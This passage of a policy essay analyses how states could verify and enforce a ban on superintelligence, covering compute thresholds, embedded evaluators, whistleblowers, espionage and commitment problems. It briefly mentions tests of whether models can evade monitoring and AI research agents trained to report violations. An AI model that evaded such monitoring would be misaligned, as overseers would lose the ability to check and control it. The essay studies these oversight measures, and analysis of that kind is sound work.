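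Hiding information from an ordinary hacker is much easier than stopping a government from tampering with chips in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component despite its high security certification, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also each have to trust security features in the other's chips.

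### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting builders and suppliers. A whistleblower programme could show employees what their employer has declared, give them regular private meetings with inspectors, and reward them for reporting violations. Governments could set up such a programme quickly, and it could cover all four of the inspectors' tasks.

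It is unclear how well relying on insiders to report violations would work. Suppose that each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does is about 87% in a team of 200, but only 18% in a team of 20. A government with strong security services could choose a small team, watch them closely and threaten their families. Such a team could also accomplish more as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI research agents to report violations, though somebody could remove that training.

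The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China include self-reporting, but argues that external verification is still necessary. An outsider who works inside a company every day could learn much more than one who reads its reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. These evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei regards this access as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and has committed Anthropic to it.

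Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the evaluators will come from several organisations. They will monitor, among other things, how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Satellite images can't show either of these, and both are very important to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion.

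An early example of close access shows that evaluators can be useful to the public but might give a rival little assurance. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, extensive access to internal evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Chinese officials reading the report would have to trust an American organisation's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

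Evaluators from both countries could examine the evidence themselves, if their governments let them in. China may not be ready to send any. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, many Chinese agencies have an interest in AI safety, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Even excellent evaluators can inspect only the companies that admit them, so a government could cheat by giving them full access to its best-known developers and running the forbidden project elsewhere.

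### What algorithmic progress does to compute limits

Chips and data centres are much easier to inspect than ideas, so most proposals indirectly control what a model can do by limiting the number of operations a developer may use to train it. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI based on whether a developer had made an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe. The paper uses limits on training compute as a substitute because the science of AI safety is not yet advanced enough to establish what such a case must contain.

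*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gave critics of this approach their best evidence so far. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated recent progress and that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art, yet a treaty that banned only larger training runs would have permitted them.

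Regulators had treated 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute as a natural dividing line. Anthropic called it a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish now warns that a threshold at that level can miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

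Lowering the threshold means looking for smaller projects. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ in the same time would take 1,000 chips, which is near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues think inspectors could cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published by Aaron Scher and colleagues in November 2025, sets the limit at 10²⁴. A hundred chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building, could reach that limit in 290 days.

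Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful with time. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a twenty-seventh as many in three years, and about 370 chips could train it in 290 days. Progress may be faster than that. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. The implications for dangerous abilities are less clear, because tests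 of what the models can do have not shown an equal acceleration.

Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that ASI would be harder to control if better algorithms made training runs much smaller. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) raises the same problem for Plan A, the agreement that Kokotajlo and colleagues have proposed. Plan A would make developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If a small hidden group is enough, publishing the algorithms helps cheaters. One commenter concludes in reply that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as Kokotajlo and colleagues had hoped.

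Another reply, from Vladimir Nesov, is less gloomy. Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have needed more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that with this year's better algorithms an equally capable model could take about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, but the general point is sound. A treaty banning ASI has to stop projects well beyond today's models, and nobody knows how much computing power those projects will need.

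### Limits that are harder to outgrow

Developers need computing power to discover better algorithms as well as to use them. Researchers have many ideas, most of them fail, and the only way to find the good ones is to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

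AI agents can supply more labour, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Under this model, a developer that lost 90% of its research computing power but kept all its researchers would make progress at about 35% of its former speed. Tadepalli therefore favours restricting computing power for research, which would slow the progress that makes limits on training runs obsolete. But even a 90% cut would leave substantial progress, and the model's exponents are only one modeller's choice.

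A small secret project may also gain less from new algorithms than a large one. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little or not at all in small training runs. In an example with made-up numbers, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small-scale cheater that copied the technique from a large developer would not get the full benefit.

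To limit research computing power, the parties would have to agree on what counts as research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition broad enough that a company could not escape it by renaming its work. They would rather count some harmless research than miss work that speeds up AI. They acknowledge that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler, but it would leave no extra room for safety research. A government trying to evade a treaty would try harder than any company to get around the definition, and inspectors would have to know what thousands of small experiments were for. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty forbids some kinds of research outright, which would be even harder to verify because people can develop ideas without a data centre.

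A different approach is to set limits on the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, the measure of prediction error that Cotra and Denain examined. Loss falls when a developer finds a better algorithm, even if the developer uses no more chips. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's data to show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

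Developers could also cheat on the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would make it look less capable than it was. They think a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development.

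Anthropic's proposal combines tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to AI research, and it places outside evaluators inside the companies. Developers would find these checks much harder to get around by choosing a clever algorithm. The checks also require access to the models and the people who build them, whereas the limit they would replace could be partly checked from a distance.

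Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed level of computing power or ability. They see verification as a way to keep the most advanced AI under observation while people prepare defences, and suggest that limits on chip production could give them more time. This approach is reasonable for a limit on the pace of development, but less satisfactory for an indefinite ban on ASI, which would need increasingly strict inspections and might still fail.

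### Whether a would-be winner is equally blind

A state trying to win the race has the same difficulty, because it needs to know how close its rival is. Outsiders have judged this poorly even for companies in their own country whose models anyone can use. McCandlish said in December that people generally overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses for training. The article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which examines Anthropic's Mythos model, cites one guess of about 10²⁷ operations but reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models. American intelligence agencies have information that bloggers lack, but they would have to estimate the abilities of unreleased Chinese models from buildings, chips and whatever their spies could learn.

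A country with ten times as much computing power for AI as a rival could easily become too confident in its lead. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in about two years the rival could do what the leader does today. The leader would have advanced further by then, but for a dangerous ability such as disrupting a nuclear command network, what matters is when the rival acquires it.

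Containment after a victory would be even harder, because it has to last. As the computing power needed for ASI fell, the winner would have to search for smaller and smaller projects, as treaty inspectors would. Its ASI might be better than inspectors at finding hidden projects, and might protect it from a rival that reached ASI years later with far fewer chips. The winner could then survive an oversight that would destroy an agreement between states with no ASI of their own. But the more a winner relies on its defences, the less it needs containment, and the weaker the comparison between winning and verifying a treaty becomes.

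Until someone wins the race, the United States would know more about China's AI development under an agreement than it would by racing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, of which only national intelligence is likely to work well without the other side's cooperation. The rest require China to admit inspectors, accept devices in its data centres, or let its researchers speak to foreigners. If the United States raced, it would have to rely on spying and satellite pictures alone to judge whether it was far enough ahead, while under an agreement it could also use some of the other layers.

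## Knowing more than a rival and knowing enough together

A state that wants to win a race tries to learn as much as it can about its rival while revealing as little as possible about itself. Under an agreement, however, each side has to be able to check on the other. US intelligence could learn everything about China's AI programme without giving Beijing any more confidence in Washington. A government that caught the other cheating might also have to convince allies and chip suppliers before they would help to stop it.

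### Why evidence of cheating often stays secret

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese data centre tells the CIA that the site is training a forbidden model. If the United States publishes the report, Chinese investigators will work out who could have known, and the CIA will probably lose its source. If the United States keeps the report secret, the engineer is safe but nobody else has a reason to act.

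Military planners face a similar choice with any weapon or sensor that works only while it is secret, as Green and Long (2019) explain in *Conceal or Reveal?* Revealing it may impress a rival, but may also help the rival find a countermeasure. Green and Long, whose main case is the American tracking of Soviet submarines, argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it. By that standard, the United States could safely show satellite pictures of a new data centre, because China already knows about the satellites and cannot easily hide a building that size. It would be much more reluctant to reveal that it was reading a developer's messages through a software flaw, because an engineer might fix the flaw in a day. Governments are likely to be most reluctant to make public use of the sources from which they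 learn most about AI research.

A state can sometimes reveal a capability while hiding how it works. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a response to Green and Long, gives the example of a navy that reveals it can hit ships at a certain range but keeps the technical details of its missiles secret. Similarly, American officials could name a hidden data centre in a private meeting without explaining how they found it. This might be enough to deter China, since Chinese officials would know whether the accusation was true. It would not convince a country that makes chip-producing machines and has to decide whether to cut off a large customer.

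Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to expose violations but fear giving away their sources and methods. An international organisation that can keep secrets could receive the intelligence, analyse it and act on it. Carnegie and Carson studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. They add that sharing intelligence gives governments with good spies some quiet influence over the inspectors. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers such sharing risky for both spy agencies and inspectors but critical to effective verification.

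An inspectorate of this kind for AI would make American intelligence superiority more useful to an agreement. A secret tip could send inspectors to a site, and what they found could serve as evidence independent of the tip. China would still need to believe that the CIA was not just using the tips to choose which Chinese buildings to look inside.

Publicizing a violation has dangers even when the evidence is good. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a set of rules, because everyone learns how common cheating is and feels more threatened by it. Under a ban on ASI, publicly announcing that one country was six months from building it might lead others to race to catch up. The accuser would often do better to confront the violator in private first.

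### How much inspection both sides can accept

An inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this transparency-security tradeoff the main impediment to arms control. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wanted to prove its innocence could let the other side inspect.

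In their model, two states bargain over a dispute. One could arm in secret, and the other, the monitoring state, wants to prevent this. In each round, the monitoring state either acts against its rival, for example by attacking or building up its own arms, or offers a peaceful settlement. The rival decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm. Without a deal, the rival arms, and the monitoring state may respond with war or a build-up. A deal would spare both states this expense and damage, and the monitoring state can use part of the saving to reward compliance.

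The deal has to meet a **transparency requirement**, which makes secret cheating unattractive:

δ[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, k is the cost of that round, and t is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. N is what the cheater would have once newly armed, P is what it would have if caught and punished, and S is the total saving from the deal. The factor δ makes next round's benefits worth slightly less than this round's. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater would lose multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating.

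The deal must also meet a **security requirement**, because inspectors learn things that would help their own side in a war:

1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ T

W is what the monitoring state could get by attacking after its inspectors had looked around. C is what the other state would have if it expelled the inspectors and then failed to arm. T is everything the two states have to share over time. W and C are what each state could get by abandoning the deal, so if they add up to more than T, no way of sharing the benefits can keep both states in it.

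An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements interact. Let T be 10, δ 0.9, λ 0.2 and k 0.1. Without inspections, a war would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the other with 3, but a newly armed state would have 9 of the 10. The monitoring state's own spies and satellites detect 10% of attempts. Suppose that inspectors improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war by as much as they reduce the other state's.

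| Wartime gain from each extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe to allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 40% |

In the third row, the two states could agree only on inspections that detect between 54% and 56% of attempts. In the last row, no detection rate is acceptable to both. Inspections that would satisfy the monitoring state would also make an attack so attractive that the other state could not safely allow them, so both go without a deal that would have left them better off.

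The top row illustrates a result that Coe and Vaynman find remarkably counterintuitive. If inspections reveal nothing except whether a state is arming, a deal is always possible, however decisive the forbidden weapon is and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect inspections, a cheater would be caught at once and end up no better off than without a deal, and both sides would lose the deal's savings. So the power of ASI does not by itself make a treaty impossible. But this result assumes that the parties can make inspections as reliable as they like by allowing more access. That is reasonable for missile factories, but nobody yet knows whether it is true of AI research.

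### What better spies do to the range

If the monitoring state in the example could detect 43% of attempts by itself, it would not need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspectors a closed deal, and it avoids the tradeoff. Closed deals are the best argument that intelligence superiority also supports cooperation, since a state that can find a rival's secret projects from outside can sign an agreement without asking for access.

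But both sides have to be satisfied, and Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both can arm and both can monitor. Intelligence superiority means that the United States detects a great deal in China while China detects little in the United States. As American security improved, China would need more inspections of American laboratories before it could trust a deal, and those inspections would expose American secrets. The United States may have some advantage because China can learn a lot about American activities from newspapers, court cases and company announcements. During the Cold War, American officials thought this openness put them at a disadvantage, so they favoured inspections, while the more closed Soviet Union resisted inspections.

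A state with good spies can also gain more from an inspection. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. By 1996 Iraq had suspended them, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the war of 2003.

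China would similarly worry that American inspectors in its data centres might learn where to plant malicious software or which power supply to bomb. The more capable American intelligence is, the less inspection the United States needs, but the more dangerous any given inspection is for China. In the model, the first effect makes a deal easier and the second makes it harder, and neither is always larger.

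### Whether AI is in a dead zone for arms control

The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on the technology. Almost all technologies have both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare them by how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and by how integrated they are, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. If the two versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used, close inspection will expose many unrelated secrets. Arms control is most likely to succeed when the military version is easy to distinguish and the technology is not widely integrated.

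Vaynman and Volpe applied this to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and it is deeply integrated into both sectors. An algorithm that optimises supply chains can also coordinate a swarm of attack drones. They therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but inspecting an AI model's algorithms, training data and uses might reveal a great deal about both the armed forces and the economy.

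Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Members might have to put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware and isolated networks, and make their decisions easier for humans to trace. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same standards to get advanced military AI from its members. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Certified wood, for example, sells at a premium, and American chemical companies faced losses of as much as $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

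A cartel like this could make drones and missiles easier to count, but it would not keep anyone from building ASI. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in a note that the cartel is possible only if being first to AGI gives no state a massive advantage in eliminating its adversaries. They also assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time. Anyone who wants to race because ASI would be decisive has already rejected those assumptions, so the cartel addresses a different and milder problem.

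### Whether an ASI project is easier to single out

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think a ban on ASI differs on both of Vaynman and Volpe's criteria. An ASI project would need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. And until someone builds an ASI, no hospital, bank or army can depend on one. States could reduce the remaining risk of exposing secrets by keeping the training of advanced models in separate facilities from military AI. Katzke and Futerman add that the benefits of avoiding a race are so large that states should accept a fairly high risk of exposing some secrets.

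Their reply is a good answer to the claim that inspectors would have to examine every use of AI, since inspectors could ignore medical software and most chatbots and concentrate on a small number of very large sites. But the leading commercial developers own many of those sites, and in 2026 their ordinary work is hard to separate from an ASI project. The same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The models also have many uses. Kimi K3, which got about halfway through a simulated attack on a company network, is a general-purpose model. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had put Claude, its commercial model, on a Top Secret network to help the US government's nuclear security agency evaluate risks. If ASI arrives, it may well be the next product in a series like these, with no separate project for inspectors to find.

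A treaty could avoid part of this problem by banning all training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure computing power but not judge intentions. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, when governments could not tell whether a factory was making civilian or military vehicles. Governments could have banned all mechanised vehicles, but this would have done enormous damage to the civilian economy. A ban on the largest training runs would be less drastic because companies could keep selling their existing models, but they would lose the improvements that their investors are paying for. If better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous, the ban would have to cover much more ordinary AI work.

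The claim that ASI is not integrated also needs a qualification. Nobody uses ASI yet, but companies already compete using the people, code and chips that might produce it. An inspector could hardly examine their work on ASI without also seeing the work they compete on.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace shows how much a developer may want to hide, even from other companies in its own country. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to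 1.3 or 3 times.

At the low end of that range, Anthropic was making as much progress each year as it used to make in about 16 months, and at the high end, as much as it used to make in three years. A rival government deciding whether it could safely slow down would want to know which was closer to the truth, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that could have helped. The transparency-security tradeoff is particularly severe here because information about how fast a laboratory is moving can also help others move faster, whereas a photograph of a missile silo doesn't help anyone build the missile.

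Publishing everything might not have settled the question, though. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to fit it together. The arrangement also had some safeguards, since METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether important findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

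METR staff read a private version of Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but disagreed about its early-warning threshold, thinking it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it. Readers who trust METR can learn its conclusions without seeing the confidential material.

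### Checks that reveal only whether a state complies

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms at its own most secret factories. In the second round of talks it proposed close inspection of only one production site. American engineers devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. The Soviet Union might still have hidden some violations, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the new approach reduced the security risks enough for both sides to sign.

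The closest equivalent for AI would be a separate, jointly checked data centre that repeats a sample of a developer's work and reveals little more than a verdict. It would move the parties towards the top row of the earlier table, where more detection has no downside for the inspected state. Each government could study the equipment's design before anyone installed it, and so would have a firmer basis for trust than a foreign evaluator's word.

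The missile sensor had a much simpler job, however, because it only had to detect whether a missile was a banned type. A rule against "research towards ASI" would need someone to interpret it. Equipment that reports only a yes or a no is best suited to rules about quantities, such as the number of operations in a training run. If the equipment reported a violation, the accused state could claim a malfunction, and the other state would want to see the evidence that the equipment was supposed to protect. The parties would have to agree in advance on how much more access to allow after an alarm.

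A trusted third party could do the same job using human judgment. Coe and Vaynman point out that, in principle, an inspectorate that told the parties only whether each was complying would remove the tradeoff. In practice, a state might fear, as Iraq had reason to, that the inspectors were biased or that its rival had recruited some of them. An inspectorate for AI would be an especially attractive target, because anyone who penetrated it could steal the research of the leading developers in both countries.

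### When each side spies on the other

Rivals may already reveal a good deal to each other without meaning to. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND collection that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their intellectual property. If China and the United States can spy on each other's laboratories, both governments may have a fair idea of whether the other is building something forbidden, without either having to invite inspectors or admit to anything. Coe and Vaynman say espionage did much to make the naval treaties between the world wars verifiable, since battleships under construction were hard to hide from spies and newspapers.

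This is more dangerous with AI than it was with battleships. A spy who counted ships in a dockyard couldn't steal one, but a hacker who gets far enough into a developer's network to identify the model in training might be able to copy it. Developers therefore have good reason to shut spies out, and a government racing to ASI would insist on it. If the United States succeeded, China would lose sight of American research when it most wanted to see it, and might reasonably suspect that the Americans had something new to hide.

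Spying also reassures a state only if it trusts what its spies report. If a government suspects that its rival has found its spies and is feeding them false information, it may discount even accurate reports of compliance. Spying also does little to reassure the state being spied on. American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic cables in 1921, which helped the United States bargain but gave Japan no confidence in American intentions. Mutual espionage is useful as a second check on other evidence, but it is hard to base an agreement on access that each side is trying to deny the other.

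Rival states could agree to remain visible to each other in ways that would not help either copy the other's technology. For instance, they might promise to keep large data centres above ground, where satellites can see them, while doing all they can to protect the models inside. They would give up some of the secrecy a racing state would want.

### Whether uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI

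The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is the long and ambiguous period before AGI arrives, because states tend to assume the worst when they do not know what a rival can do. In the early nuclear age, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster development could be safer if governments could follow one another's progress. AGI might even help them avoid war by showing leaders how an adversary was likely to interpret their actions.

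Kreps does not think speed is enough. The argument depends on moderate transparency, in which governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training, and Kreps acknowledges that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could be at a disadvantage. The case for moving quickly is weakest here, because competition gives developers a reason to hide the information that would reduce uncertainty, as Anthropic's redactions did. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes a shared understanding less likely. Brundage, who expects rapid change, thinks speed is itself a danger because companies and governments moving quickly may be tempted to neglect safety and security.

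If Kreps is right about ambiguity, intelligence superiority solves only half of the problem, because the state with better information can see how large its lead is but its rival has to guess. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, and a government that wrongly believes its enemy is about to disarm it may attack needlessly. The leading state would then be safer if its rival could see more, but only if the truth is reassuring. If the leading state really was a few months from being able to destroy its rival's nuclear forces, a clear view of its progress could persuade the rival to strike while it still could.

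## Enforcement: stopping a violator and reassuring a state that complies

A government that discovers a forbidden AI project has to be able to respond. "Enforcement" can mean any of three different powers, and a state can have one without the others.

**Imposing terms** means making a rival obey rules it never accepted. The United States would need this power if it built ASI and then ordered China to shut down its own project.

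**Punishing a breach** means making a state regret breaking rules it did accept, for example by cutting off its supply of chips.

**Binding oneself** means making a promise impossible to break, or at least ensuring serious consequences for breaking it. A government might store its spare chips in a warehouse that it could not open without foreign inspectors noticing.

To contain a rival by force, a state has to be able to impose terms on it. A state that strong can usually also punish a breach of an agreement, which is easier because each party already gets something from the agreement that the others can take away. But the parties also have to bind themselves, and strength does not help a state do that and may even make it harder.

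An agreement between the United States and China might still require them to impose terms on countries that had not signed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses a 2023 article in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the signatories of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. Two superpowers acting together could stop most countries far more easily than either could stop the other.

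### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is also promising not to shoot a victim who hands it over, because a victim who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to obey.

The earlier calculation of how often inspectors must catch a cheater assumed that a state that complied would be safe. Suppose again that complying is worth R = 6, undetected cheating T = 100 and getting caught P = −94. Now let e be the chance that the other side inflicts the same punishment on a state that has complied. The state will comply when the chance of catching a cheater, d, satisfies

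d ≥ [T − R + e(R − P)] / (T − P).

| Chance of punishment despite complying (e) | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the punishment is mild (P = 2), raising e from zero to 50% only increases the required detection rate from 96% to 98%. Harsh punishments deter cheating better, but they lose much of their value if the target doubts that complying will keep it safe.

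### Why a stronger enforcer is harder to trust

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational governments from reaching one. One obstacle is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which at least one side cannot be trusted to keep a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon argued that this problem explains preventive wars. A declining state may fight because the rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger.

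An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to ASI. Suppose the United States and China share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. A war now would destroy 20 and leave each with 40, so both would prefer an even split of 50 each. But the United States will have ASI after the first year, and China will then be able to hold on to only 5% of the benefits. Even if the United States gave China all 10 in the first year, China could expect only 4.5 of the remaining 90, for a total of 14.5. China would do better to fight at once and get 40, even though both countries would be better off if China could believe an American promise of 50.

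With these numbers, China will keep the peace only if it expects to hold at least a third of the benefits in the later years. An American promise of a third is not enough, because China has to be able to insist on its share. The better the United States becomes at imposing its will, the less China can insist on, and the less it can rely on an American promise of restraint. This is the main reason to think the power to enforce might hinder an agreement.

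Fearon described several kinds of commitment problem, and Powell (2006) found that a large, rapid shift in power is the basic mechanism behind them. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops ASI and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mostly because of commitment problems.

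In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before it became dominant that would bind it afterwards, since ordinary international pressure would no longer work. But a dominant United States might still be constrained. Delaney distinguishes between being able to defeat any rival and being able to do so with negligible losses. The United States might be sure of winning a confrontation with China but still avoid one, because it would lose trade, divert resources from its own rapid growth, or risk a few surviving Chinese warheads hitting American cities. China's safety would then depend on these losses and risks remaining large.

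A state could also build its promise into the technology. Rendall and colleagues mention the idea that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same instructions. China would have to verify that the AI followed these instructions and that there was no second ASI without them. Researchers cannot yet prove what a model will refuse to do, even with full access to it. Delaney also expects that the United States might be reluctant to constrain itself in this way.

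The commitment problem is much worse for some agreements than for others. Under McGuire's plan to widen the American lead before negotiating, China would have to trust a rival that was already much stronger and still getting stronger. Under an early ban on ASI, neither state would get that strong. Each would still have to trust the other not to cheat, which is difficult, but neither would have to rely on the goodwill of a country it could no longer hurt.

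### Whether anyone can force a nuclear power to stop

Thirty years after his paper on war, Fearon argued in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to cause such a large shift in power between nuclear states. He considers the two ways ASI might free a state from the threat of retaliation: a disarming first strike and a perfect missile defence.

To destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles and hit them almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. The defender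 could make this harder by adding decoys, or by moving missile submarines to an inland lake where enemy forces could not follow.

An ASI might not have to attack the weapons one at a time if it could disable the rival's nuclear command network, as in Adler's example. Fearon replies that governments can isolate these networks more thoroughly and protect radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Any damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

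Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely. An attacker could use missiles that change course unpredictably, along with many decoys, or do without missiles altogether. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and they might bring in small nuclear devices the same way.

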